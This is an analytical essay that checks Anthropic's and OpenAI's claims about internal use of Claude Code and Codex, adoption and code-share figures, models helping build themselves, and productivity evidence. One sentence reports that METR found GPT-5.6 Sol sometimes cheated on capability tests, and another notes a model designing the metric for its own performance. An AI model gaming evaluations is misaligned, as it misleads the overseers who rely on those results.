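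The American Bazaar reported another version of this figure from Anthropic's Dianne Penn, who said employees had used the new model for website designs, interactive games and up to 45 minutes of coding work, building and editing test cases over and over. Penn seems to have meant time spent working with the model, while the post gave 45 minutes as the time a person would have needed. One may be a garbled form of the other. Her remark also suggests that staff had worked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet before its release, which the post did not state. She did not say whether they ran it inside Claude Code.

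Anthropic wrote that, "based on our usage", it planned to make tool calls more reliable, support long-running commands, improve the terminal display and give Claude a better understanding of its own abilities. Staff had presumably run into problems in all four areas.

In its launch post, Anthropic told customers they would get the same tools "we use to build and improve Claude" and said it wanted to learn from how customers used them. So it presented staff use as a recommendation and customer use as a source of information for future models.

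### OpenAI's post of 16 May 2025

OpenAI made a more modest claim, writing that its technical teams "have started using Codex as part of their daily toolkit". That fits a product whose first line of code was about seven weeks old. OpenAI said engineers were handing routine jobs to Codex and forming new habits, such as planning tasks at the start of the day and leaving background work to the agent. It said this helped them ship faster but gave no measurement.

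The post did include one number from inside the company, codex-1's score on a private benchmark of OpenAI's own engineering tasks. OpenAI showed the score in a chart but did not say how many tasks there were, who chose them or what counted as a pass. It gave more detail about SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark in the same chart, saying that it had left out 23 problems that would not run on its systems.

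Outsiders could not repeat the private test. Its score measured how many selected tasks the model could solve, and a model could solve most of them even if engineers gave it very little of their work.

### What both companies left out

Neither post gave the number of staff who used the tool, the date they started, or the share of the company's code that the tool had written. Neither described any incident during staff use, such as an agent deleting files or breaking a live service. OpenAI warned customers that they still had to review all of the agent's code by hand, but did not say how well its own engineers had followed this practice.

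Launch posts are advertisements, and few software companies publish figures on how their staff use their own tools. But Anthropic had a chart of its staff users and could have given a number. Early adoption was impressive and would have made good publicity, so Anthropic probably did not omit the number to hide a poor result. It had more reason to leave out the share of its code written by Claude Code, which it later disclosed was very small and which would have looked odd beside the word "indispensable".

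In its collection of staff stories, OpenAI named six kinds of team that used Codex daily, including security, infrastructure and performance engineering, but published none of the usage data behind the stories. The document is undated but describes Codex as still in research preview, which places it between 16 May 2025, when the preview began, and 6 October 2025, when OpenAI announced general availability.

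### Anthropic's figures on users

In its earliest claims, Anthropic described adoption among its engineers as universal. In May 2025 the Claude Code team told Latent Space that all engineers and researchers had received access and "pretty soon everyone was using it every day". That summer *Software engineering with GenAI in 2025*, a set of conference slides by Orosz (2025), quoted Anthropic as saying that its engineers "all started using it every day".

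Orosz's *How Claude Code is built*, published that September, gives lower numbers. About 20% of the engineering team used the tool on the first day of its wider staff release in November 2024, and 50% were using it by the fifth day. By September 2025, more than 80% of the engineers who write code used it day to day. The 80% figure excludes engineers who don't write code, such as some managers, so the share of the whole department was probably lower. If up to a fifth of the engineers who write code were still not using it regularly ten months after the staff release, "everyone" was an exaggeration.

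Adoption was still fast by industry standards. Orosz's slides cite a study of 38,000 developers by DX, a company that measures developer productivity. In that study, half of the developers at the median company used any kind of AI tool weekly, compared with about 60% at the top companies.

In December, Anthropic (2025) published a survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers, conducted that August. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work, compared with 28% a year earlier. Anthropic recruited 68 of them through Slack posts and the other 64 by messaging 207 people on 20 teams, of whom 31% replied. People with strong feelings about Claude were probably more likely to answer, as Anthropic acknowledged. The answers also weren't anonymous, which may have discouraged employees from criticizing their employer's product.

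The 28% may include use of other companies' products, because Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked respondents what percentage of their work in the previous year had involved "Claude/other AI tools". Respondents picked from five bands, each 20 points wide, so the average also depends on the value given to each band. If Anthropic used midpoints, for example, someone who had barely used AI would count as 10%.

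The 28% figure is also for August 2024, before Cherny had joined the company, so it cannot include Claude Code. It covers any help people got from chatbots and older tools. Work that "involved" Claude is a much broader category than work Claude did. More than half of the respondents said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work to Claude.

### OpenAI's figures on users

OpenAI published its first adoption figure on 6 October 2025, when *Codex is now generally available* (2025) reported that nearly all OpenAI engineers used Codex, up from just over half in July. The post did not define use, which could have meant anything from once a month to all day. Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) was more specific, reporting that 95% of the company's engineers used Codex every week.

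The figure closest to the launch is from July, when just over half of OpenAI's engineers were using Codex. That was two months after the public release, so most were probably not using it before then. The launch post's phrase "technical teams" was accurate but could easily have suggested wider use. OpenAI's July figure was also close to the DX median, although DX counted any AI tool and OpenAI counted only Codex. Including engineers who used ChatGPT instead would have raised OpenAI's figure.

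The most detailed source is *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, June 2026), which analysed usage records from customers and OpenAI's own workers. It counted a worker as a Codex user after a single use in the previous 28 days. The denominator was everyone active on either ChatGPT or Codex in those 28 days, so an employee who used neither was excluded. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* reported the result as nearly 98% of employees, up from roughly 40% in August 2025. The 40% covers all staff, including lawyers and recruiters, while July's "just over half" covers only engineers, so the lower August figure does not show a decline.

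The Next Web fairly stressed that every number came from a company with a product to sell and a possible stock market listing ahead. All of the paper's authors were affiliated with OpenAI, including two academics who worked as its paid contractors, and OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, reviewed the text. Johnston and colleagues do mention training sessions, a broad internal effort to adopt Codex, and the absence of any limit on how much AI staff could use, though The Next Web complained that the paper did not address whether OpenAI encouraged its employees to use the tool. They also warn that OpenAI is an unusually favourable environment and does not represent a typical organisation.

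### Users and volume at OpenAI

OpenAI also published figures on how much people used Codex, based on output tokens, the small units of text that a model generates. This usage rose much later than the number of users. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), ChatGPT remained the default AI tool for work inside the company for the first few months after Codex's public release. Through August 2025, the average worker got less than 10% of their output tokens from Codex.

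About 40% of staff used Codex that month. Across all staff, an average of less than 10% of each person's tokens came from Codex. Even if the other 60% got none from it, the average among its users would have been below 25%, since 0.4 × 25% = 10%. Most Codex users at OpenAI were therefore still doing most of their AI work in ChatGPT.

Engineers went through the same stages a little earlier. In November 2025, 95% of them used Codex every week, but it did not make up most of the average engineer's usage until December. Its share of that usage had passed 90% by March 2026 and reached 99% by June.

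Codex accounted for 99.8% of all tokens generated across the company in June. This figure gives heavy users more weight than the average worker's share, which is calculated for each person and then averaged. If one engineer generates 1,000 tokens, all in ChatGPT, and a colleague generates 9,000, all in Codex, the average share is 50% but the company's share is 90%. Johnston and colleagues found a gap of this kind among engineers at OpenAI's business customers, where Codex's share averaged 26.8% per engineer but was 88.3% of their combined tokens.

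These percentages compare Codex with ChatGPT and leave out human work, so they don't measure how much of OpenAI's code AI wrote. An engineer who wrote all their code by hand, asked Codex one question a month and never used ChatGPT would count as 100% Codex. The tokens also include plans, explanations and legal documents. OpenAI's adoption reports don't give the share of merged code written by AI, so they contain nothing comparable to the figures Anthropic published that same month.

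### How could half the engineers produce so little code?

Those figures appeared in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark on the automation of AI development. Before Claude Code's public launch, Claude's share of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase was "in the low single digits", even though half of the engineers were using the tool by its fifth day, about three months before the launch.

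Both can be true, because one number is based on people and the other on lines of code. Suppose half of a company's engineers use the tool, it writes 6% of their merged lines, and users and non-users merge the same amount of code per person. The tool then writes 3% of the company's merged code (0.5 × 6%).

Cherny's own use gives a rough check. WorkOS reported that he remembered the early tool writing perhaps 10 to 20% of his code. If half of the engineers had relied on it as heavily as he did, Claude would have written 5 to 10% of the company's code, which is more than "low single digits" normally means. The typical user must therefore have relied on the tool less than its inventor did. Some of the people counted in the first five days were probably just trying it out of curiosity.

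The work that staff gave Claude Code also produced few lines of code. For the December 2025 study, Anthropic used an automated tool to analyse 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025. Most of February fell before the launch on the 24th, and that month's transcripts are the best published evidence of how staff were using Claude Code at the time. Only 14.3% of the February transcripts involved building a new feature, and 1% involved design or planning. By August those shares had risen to 36.9% and 9.9%.

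An engineer who asks how a piece of code works may merge nothing afterwards, and an hour of debugging can end in a one-line change. In February the average task scored 3.2 on a five-point difficulty scale, a level Anthropic illustrated with troubleshooting a Python import error. Claude Code took at most about ten actions in a row before a person stepped in, compared with about 21 in August. These results make the "low single digits" figure easier to believe, but they can't confirm it directly because the study's transcript sample shows how the mix of tasks changed, not how much work staff did in total.

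Some of the discrepancy may come from measurement. Anthropic acknowledged that its system for attributing code to Claude has gaps, and these seem likely to affect early use of a new tool. The phrase "before Claude Code launched" is also vague and might cover months when hardly anyone had the tool. Either problem would make Claude's true share in early 2025 higher than reported. But even if the system had missed half of Claude's lines, the corrected share would still be below 10%.

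"Indispensable" was too strong a word for what Claude Code was to Anthropic's engineers as a group in February 2025, because nearly all of the code they merged still came from other sources. It may have been indispensable to the people who built it, and a debugging aid can be very valuable without writing much code.

### How Anthropic counts Claude's share

By May 2026 Claude's share had passed 80%. Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more. According to a footnote in the report, their estimate is higher because it includes scripts and experimental code, much of which engineers never merge. The 80% figure is the number of lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude, divided by all merged lines.

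Anthropic calls its method conservative. Lines count as not Claude's if the attribution system misses them, or if neither Claude nor a person wrote them, such as code generated automatically by other programs. If Claude wrote 80 of every 100 merged lines, people wrote 10 and a generator produced 10, Anthropic would report 80%, but Claude would have written 89% of the lines that came from Claude or a person (80 of 90). The 80% and 90% figures could therefore describe much the same situation, even without counting the scripts.

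The method can also overstate Claude's role. Counting lines gives a long, repetitive file more weight than a short, difficult fix. Code that an engineer may have specified in detail, corrected twice and reviewed still counts as Claude's work. The total amount of code grew several-fold over the period, so the rise in Claude's share does not mean that people typed proportionally less code themselves.

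Outsiders cannot check either figure because the codebase is private. Anthropic has an interest in a high figure for 2026, which advertises Claude and supports the report's argument that AI is speeding up its own development. A low figure for early 2025 makes the rise look steeper, but it also undercuts what the company told customers at the time, and it fits the transcripts and Cherny's recollection. Claude's share of the code probably did rise from a few percent to more than half in about fifteen months, even if the exact percentages are wrong.

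The largest remaining gap is incident data. None of the later adoption reports includes a count of the mistakes either agent made while staff were using it before launch. Anthropic did examine past claude.ai failures and found that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them, but it did not separate bugs in code written by people from bugs in code written by Claude.

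### What became public, and when

| Fact | What the company said at launch | When and where it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Start of wide staff use of Claude Code | Nothing | September 2025, *How Claude Code is built*: November 2024 |
| Number of Claude Code users on the staff | "Our team" | September 2025, *How Claude Code is built*: about 20% of the engineering team on day one and 50% by day five; over 80% of engineers who write code by September 2025 |
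| What staff did with Claude Code | Three kinds of task | December 2025, Anthropic: new features in 14.3% of February 2025 transcripts |
| Share of staff work involving Claude | Nothing | December 2025, Anthropic: 28% in August 2024 and 59% in August 2025, as estimated by 132 staff |
| Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code | Nothing | June 2026, Anthropic: low single digits before the launch, over 80% in May 2026 |
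| Start of staff use of the Codex cloud agent | Teams "have started" | No exact date; French-Owen's essay of July 2025 puts the first line of code seven weeks before launch |
| Number of engineers using Codex | "Technical teams" | October 2025, OpenAI: just over half of engineers in July, nearly all by October; November 2025, OpenAI: 95% weekly |
| Share of all OpenAI staff using Codex | Nothing | June 2026, The Next Web: roughly 40% in August 2025, nearly 98% by June 2026, among staff active on ChatGPT or Codex |
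| Codex's share of OpenAI's merged code | Nothing | No figure in OpenAI's later adoption reports |
| Incidents during staff use before launch | Nothing from either company | No count in either company's later adoption reports |

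## Did the tools help build their own successors?

AI "building itself" may mean any of four things: a coding tool writes its own code, a coding tool writes other products, an early version of a model helps its developers finish that model, or a model designs and trains its successor without human help. By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had reported examples of only the first three, though Anthropic had warned that the fourth could come sooner than most institutions were ready for.

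Only training changes what a model can do. Editing Claude Code's harness changes the tools and context Claude gets, which may improve its work, but doesn't change Claude itself. Most of what people call self-building is work on the harness or the servers that run the model.

### How much of their own code did the tools write?

In May 2025, Latent Space's hosts asked how much of its own code Claude Code had written. They remarked that the developer of Aider, another coding tool, always gave this figure for his. Cherny put it at 80 to 90%, and Wu pointed out that people reviewed a lot of that code. Cherny said the team usually let Claude write first, and a person stepped in if the result wasn't good. He preferred to write some parts by hand, such as intricate changes to the data model, because he had strong opinions about them and found it easier to do the work than to explain it.

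This estimate is believable, even though Claude had written only a few percent of Anthropic's merged code before the launch three months earlier. Claude Code was a new and fairly small program, its developers had picked programming tools that Claude was already good at, and they were presumably Claude Code's keenest users.

In the December post that Willison reproduced, Cherny said he had merged 259 pull requests in thirty days, or almost nine a day. He said they added 40,000 lines and removed 38,000, and that Claude Code with Opus 4.5 had written all of them. The code grew by only 2,000 lines, so most of the work must have replaced or reorganised existing code. Cherny did not say who reviewed the changes, which averaged 2,600 lines a day, including weekends. One person could hardly have read that much code closely while doing anything else.

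Cherny's experience may not have been typical of the company. In January 2026 he said AI wrote "pretty much" 100% of Anthropic's code, according to Landymore's Futurism article *OpenAI’s Latest AI Was Created Using “Itself,” Company Claims*. Four months later, Anthropic put the AI-written share of its merged code at more than 80%, which it called a conservative measurement.

OpenAI has said that Codex builds most of Codex. The company uses that name for both models and harnesses, but here it presumably means the code for the harness and the apps rather than the model itself. A model's abilities are stored in its weights, a huge collection of numbers that training adjusts automatically, and neither people nor agents write those line by line.

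### Cowork and the Sora app

Anthropic launched Claude Cowork in January 2026 as a version of Claude Code for people who don't program, for tasks such as organising files or filling in expense claims. Cherny said Claude Code wrote "pretty much" all of Cowork, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork was built in under two weeks using Claude Code*. Felix Rieseberg, who helped build Cowork, said the app took about a week and a half to build.

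Latent Space's introduction to a later interview, *Why Anthropic Thinks AI Should Have Its Own Computer*, went further, saying that Cowork "wrote itself", which is impossible because Cowork did not exist yet. Rieseberg was more careful, telling Latent Space that the "10 day number" needed an important qualifier because Anthropic had been making prototypes along these lines for about a year and a half and his team chose the best pieces. The team never considered rewriting Claude Code, which runs inside Cowork on a virtual machine (a simulated computer kept separate from the user's own). He compared this to using React to build a website rather than writing React first.

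The ten days cover the assembly of Cowork, much as French-Owen's seven weeks covered the last stage of work on the Codex cloud agent. Claude Code may well have written nearly all the new code, but that code was only part of the product.

OpenAI gave a fuller account of its Android app for Sora, a video generator that it has since withdrawn. Four engineers worked on the app from 8 October to 5 November 2025, according to *How we used Codex to build Sora for Android in 28 days* (Hum and Marsan, 2025). Employees could try a version after 18 days, and the app launched publicly ten days later. Hum and Marsan estimated that Codex wrote 85% of the code.

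The engineers first designed the app's architecture and navigation themselves, set up logins and basic networking, and built a few features from start to finish as examples for Codex to copy. When they asked Codex to build a settings screen with almost no context, the results were unreliable. The results were far better when they also told it to follow the pattern of an existing screen. They also asked Codex to build the entire app from the iPhone version in one go, but soon gave up because the result technically worked but was not good enough to use.

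The iPhone version helped a great deal because other people at OpenAI had already decided what Sora should do and how it should communicate with the servers. Codex could therefore translate much of the logic from Swift, a language for Apple devices, into Kotlin, which is common on Android. It could not open the app on a phone and notice that scrolling felt wrong, so the engineers did that. They spent more time directing and reviewing Codex than writing code, and they always had more to review. The 85% overstates Codex's share of the work because the engineers' 15% included most of the decisions that shaped the rest.

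Hum and Marsan wrote that the team had not used a secret model, but an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex, which anyone could use by the time they published their account in December. Customers probably didn't have that early version in October, in which case staff built the Sora app, a commercial product, with an unreleased model.

### What GPT-5.3-Codex did

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". Neither a self-written harness nor an Android app would justify that description. OpenAI supported it with a list of jobs that staff had given to Codex:

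| Job | Who was in charge | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and debugging the training run | Research team | The model |
| Tracking patterns during training and proposing fixes | Research team | The analysis, and the model if researchers adopted a fix |
| Building apps to compare the model's behaviour with that of earlier models | Research team | The analysis |
| Adapting the harness to the new model | Engineering team | The product |
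| Finding context bugs and the cause of low cache hit rates | Members of the engineering team | The product |
| Adding and removing servers as traffic changed | The launch team | The product |
| Measuring how much work the model did per turn in alpha testing | One researcher | The analysis |
| Building data pipelines and charts for the alpha results | A data scientist | The analysis |

Debugging the training run comes closest to helping build a successor. A large run can go wrong because chips fail, the code has a bug or the learning becomes unstable. An agent can watch the logs, notice that a measurement has jumped and search for the cause. Fixing a bug that has been corrupting the training data changes the finished model, while fixing a crashed machine may only save time. OpenAI did not say which kind of fault Codex found, or how many.

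It isn't entirely clear which model did this work either. In its opening summary, OpenAI credits early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex with debugging their own training, but in the detailed account it says only that researchers used "Codex", which could also have been running an older model. The early versions can't have helped debug the part of training that produced them.

The harness work affected how well the product ran. Context bugs are errors in how the harness assembles the text the model reads. A cache hit lets the servers reuse earlier computation. If the harness changes something near the beginning of a conversation, such as the order of the model's tools, the servers have to redo the computation for everything after it. A low hit rate makes Codex slower and more expensive to run, even though the model is the same.

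GPT-5.3-Codex managed server capacity during the launch, after OpenAI had finished training it. This work can't have helped create the model.

In alpha testing, a researcher wanted to know how much more work GPT-5.3-Codex got done per user instruction. The model suggested simple text-matching rules to count clarifying questions, pleased and displeased replies, and signs of progress. It ran them on all the session logs and wrote a report. According to the report, users were happier, and the model made more progress per instruction and asked fewer questions. Such rules are crude, and one that looks for the word "great" would count sarcastic uses as praise. The model had also devised the measure of its own performance, and OpenAI did not mention anyone checking a sample by hand.

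The data scientist's project was similar. The new model behaved so differently from older ones that the alpha data contained odd results. Codex helped the data scientist chart these results and summarise thousands of data points in under three minutes. Such findings could guide later training, but OpenAI gave no example of one that did.

### Did "creating itself" oversell it?

Some headlines the same day announced that Codex had built itself. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called this an overstatement and noted that OpenAI had not claimed it. It added that other software companies were already using AI for deployment, debugging and test results. The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI's new coding model GPT-5.3-Codex helped build itself during training and deployment*, was more accurate, though "helped build itself" is still vague.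 Landymore criticised OpenAI's own wording, arguing that the model had helped human coders with some of their tasks, which was far from models building new models autonomously.

The details mostly support the critics. People were in charge of every job on the list, and only the training work could have changed the model. "Instrumental" is defensible if it means the project would have gone more slowly without Codex. "Creating itself" suggests that the model helped determine what it became, and OpenAI did not describe any fix that shaped the model in this way. But Ars Technica's comparison is slightly unfair, because very few software companies have a frontier model's training run to debug.

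OpenAI's own tests are more damaging to the claim. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches High capability in AI self-improvement when it is equivalent to a good mid-career research engineer. OpenAI ruled this out for GPT-5.3-Codex in the model's system card. In one test, a model has to reproduce changes to a large internal codebase, and hidden tests check the result. GPT-5.3-Codex scored about the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. In another, the model gets code, logs and experiment data and has to explain what caused 20 problems, each of which had delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. GPT-5.3-Codex did slightly worse than GPT-5.2-Codex. That difference may mean little, because each problem is worth five percentage points, but neither test showed a large improvement.

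The second test resembles the work OpenAI said the model did during its own training. If GPT-5.3-Codex was no better at this work than GPT-5.2-Codex, the older model could probably have helped about as much, and using the new model on itself made little difference. OpenAI's staff may have noticed benefits that these tests miss, since the new model was 25% faster and users could redirect it while it worked. They were enthusiastic about it, but the company was launching it as a product at the time, so their praise may have been partly promotional.

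### Models that sped themselves up

OpenAI's later claims were narrower. *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) credited the model with helping to improve "the infrastructure that serves it". OpenAI had been dividing the requests on each chip into a fixed number of chunks, which suited some traffic better than others. Codex analysed several weeks of traffic and wrote rules for dividing the work more flexibly, and the servers then generated tokens over 20% faster. This is better evidence than anything in the February announcement because OpenAI described the change and gave a result, but the change affected only how quickly GPT‑5.5 answered.

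GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three models that OpenAI released in July, did more of this kind of work. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reported that Sol rewrote the kernels, the low-level programs that do the model's arithmetic on the chips. These rewrites and Sol's other kernel improvements cut the cost of serving the models by 20%.

Sol also improved its own draft model. In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them all at once, which is faster than generating them one by one. If the draft model guesses *k* tokens and the main model accepts each with probability *a*, stopping at the first it rejects, each pass yields an average of (1 − *a*^(*k*+1))/(1 − *a*) tokens, including one the main model supplies itself. With four guesses and an 80% acceptance rate, that is about 3.4 tokens.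 Raising the rate to 87% gives about 3.9, roughly 15% more.

According to OpenAI, Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model, which guesses tokens for the main model to check. Sol also started the draft model's training and intervened when hardware failed or the training became unstable. OpenAI reported a gain of more than 15% in token-generation efficiency but did not publish acceptance rates. So Sol trained part of the system it runs on, but because the main model checks every guess, a better draft model makes Sol faster without making it more capable.

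OpenAI has described Sol's independence in different ways. In July it wrote that Sol had rewritten the kernels "autonomously", but in a later post it wrote that Sol had "helped optimize" this software while working with the company's technical teams. Both could be true if engineers chose the targets and checked the results while Sol wrote the code, but the later wording is the safer description of the whole project.

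Anthropic has been less specific about models working on themselves. Its June 2026 report described a routine upgrade that started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. OpenAI gave a similar account of debugging a training run but did not describe the fault. Anthropic did not say whether any of the jobs were training a new version of Claude. Its staff had Mythos Preview, one of its 2026 models, before release and may have used it on later stages of its own development, but the report did not say that they had.

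### Has a model built its successor alone?

In the same report, Anthropic wrote "We are not there yet" about an AI system that could design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Claude could often work out how to reach a goal but was much weaker at deciding which goals were worth pursuing.

In one experiment, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. Anthropic scored the results as (*P* − *F*)/(*C* − *F*), where *P* is the strong model's performance with weak supervision, *F* is the weak supervisor's own performance, and *C* is the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. For example, if *F* were 60 and *C* were 80, a *P* of 79.4 would give a score of 97%.

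The agents scored 97% after 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers had scored 23% after about a week. The agents did real research, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells, and the work didn't produce a better Claude.

Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement on 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether Claude or the researcher had the better idea. Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time and the later Mythos Preview won 64%. The comparison favoured Claude because it used only moments when the researcher had chosen badly. On 127 other moments, when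 the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time.

It is uncertain how much this weakness will hold Claude back. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Big new ideas arrive years apart. If that is right, agents could do most of the work on a new model while people gave a little direction. The model would still be a joint project. Anthropic also acknowledged that nobody knows whether current training methods can give models the missing judgement.

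A month later OpenAI announced something that sounded much closer to a model training its successor. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher gave Sol a loosely worded request to post-train Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model. Sol had to find the right settings, choose the chips, start the training script and check that everything was running. Kathy Shi, an OpenAI researcher, said a team of senior researchers might previously have done this job.

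Her colleague Jason Liu explained that most of the settings already existed, because OpenAI had used them to post-train Sol. Sol had to adapt them to a smaller model and run the job. Liu thought this would otherwise have taken two researchers perhaps two extra weeks. Sol did not design Luna, and The Decoder reports that Sol took over only after Luna's initial training.

Luna was not Sol's successor either, because it was a weaker model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the launch post for all three models, reports that Luna scored 41.9 on an index of AI research tasks, against 57.9 for Sol and 41.7 for the older GPT-5.5. Sol had helped to make this cheaper model by following a recipe that had already worked on Sol. To build a successor, it would have needed a recipe for a model better than Sol.

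OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published the same day as the launch post, stated that none of the three models reached the High threshold for self-improvement. R&D World reported that METR, the outside evaluator, also concluded that Sol did not enable fully automated AI research and development. METR had trouble measuring Sol's abilities because the model sometimes cheated on the tests. It estimated the length of the longest tasks Sol could complete half the time at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, but considered neither number robust.

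OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that, according to the company, Astra was its first model to have other models play a significant role in supervising its training. Such supervision could affect the finished model more directly than faster servers or a tidier harness would. The claim also differs from the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because the supervisors were other models rather than early versions of Astra.

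Three days after that report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The next goal, set for March 2028, was an automated AI researcher that would still work under human supervision. Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), in Fortune, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist was warning of the risks and hoping for a slowdown. OpenAI wrote that, for now, people still set its research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy its systems.

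## How much faster did the tools make the companies' work?

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per person as in 2024. That April, the company estimated that AI had less than doubled the pace of its overall progress. These figures can both be right because researchers do more than write code, and better models depend on both computing power and researchers. No published figure isolates the months before either tool's launch, so the evidence is about later use.

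### What employees reported

The weakest evidence is employees' estimates of their own productivity. In an August 2025 survey of 132 Anthropic staff, respondents estimated that Claude made them 50% more productive on average. From memory, they put the gain a year earlier at 20%.

The Anthropic questionnaire used bands for this question too, and the top band covered all gains above 100%. Someone who had just over doubled their output would have given the same answer as someone who had multiplied it by five. Since 14% of respondents chose that band, counting each of them as a 200% gain instead of 100% would add 14 percentage points to the average.

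Some people spent much more time on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to debug or clean up its code. Respondents estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened otherwise. Some of this work was useful, such as extra testing, but people usually skip the work they value least, so a 50% increase in output probably added less than 50% in value.

By March 2026 the estimates were much higher. Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded most of the extra work they took on because they had AI. Anthropic still expected the true gain to be somewhat lower.

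Anthropic first published the result without this explanation in the April system card for Mythos Preview, as an average of about 4x, probably from the same poll. Ryan Greenblatt objected in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that "4x" could mean very different things. It could mean that employees would need four times as long to do this week's tasks without AI, or that AI is as useful to the company as having everyone work four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. The first kind of 4x is much easier to achieve, because people with AI choose tasks that suit it.

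Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that the second kind of gain was about 1.55 times. A comment on the LessWrong copy of the post quoted an earlier Anthropic survey of 16 staff, whose estimates ranged from 30% to 700% with a mean of 152%. A single answer of 700% accounts for about 44 percentage points of that mean.

### Can programmers judge their own speed?

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers, allowing AI on a random selection of their tasks and forbidding it on the rest. According to Kwa, a METR researcher, the developers thought AI had cut the time their tasks took by about 20%, when it had actually increased it by about 20%.

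The slowdown finding is now out of date. The developers were using models from around the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which launched with Claude Code, and many had little experience with AI tools. They also knew their codebases extremely well, which left less for a model to add. Anthropic pointed out that the conditions that slowed them down resembled the tasks its own staff preferred not to delegate. But the trial is still a good reason to distrust self-reports, because the developers thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

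METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, but more developers were refusing to do half of their work without AI, even at $50 an hour on tasks they chose themselves (METR, 2026). Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The study therefore missed the keenest users and the tasks where AI probably helped most, so it would tend to underestimate the gain.

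METR also tried a method that needs no control group. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a researcher had GPT-5 read records of Claude Code sessions and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts. For seven of METR's technical staff in January 2026, the estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. These figures cover only tasks that staff gave to Claude Code, so they don't measure gains across a whole job.

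### Pull requests

Pull request counts don't depend on engineers' impressions of their own speed. Anthropic reported that merged pull requests per engineer per day rose by 67% when its engineering organisation adopted Claude Code. The company said this roughly corroborated the 50% gain in the survey.

OpenAI published a similar figure in October 2025, writing that its engineers "merge 70% more pull requests each week", but it gave no baseline. OpenAI's previous sentence was about the growth in Codex use since July, so the baseline may be July. It could also be the period before Codex, or engineers who didn't use Codex. The last comparison would be the least reliable, because the engineers who adopted Codex first may already have been the most productive.

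A pull request can be a one-word correction or a month's work. Agents make small corrections easy, and Anthropic classified 8.6% of its staff's Claude Code tasks in August 2025 as fixes for minor annoyances. Pull request counts can therefore rise faster than useful output, or more slowly if agents let engineers put more into each request. The similarity between the 67% and 70% figures isn't evidence that either is accurate.

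### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's June 2026 report gives two versions of the company's largest figure. The introduction says engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did "from 2021-2025". Later, the report says the typical engineer merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

The two baselines differ because output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, so an average that includes 2025 is higher than the 2024 level. For example, if output in 2025 averaged 1.5 times the earlier level, the five-year average would be 1.1 times that level, and eight times the average would be 8.8 times the 2024 figure. The 2024 baseline was probably intended, since it matches the description of Anthropic's chart. Kwa uses 2021–2024, which is equivalent because output was flat in those years.

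The word "typical" is also misleading because, as Kwa notes, the figure is total code divided by the number of contributors, which is a mean. If nine engineers merged three times as much code as before and a tenth engineer merged 53 times as much, the average would rise eightfold, but the typical engineer's output would only triple.

Anthropic called the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. The company also said it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write. That removes one motive for padding, but a model can still write 200 lines where a person would have written 100.

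Useful code may not have saved time if nobody would otherwise have written it. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic presented it as work that would not have happened without Claude, so the fixes made the company's service more reliable but did not save four years of an engineer's time.

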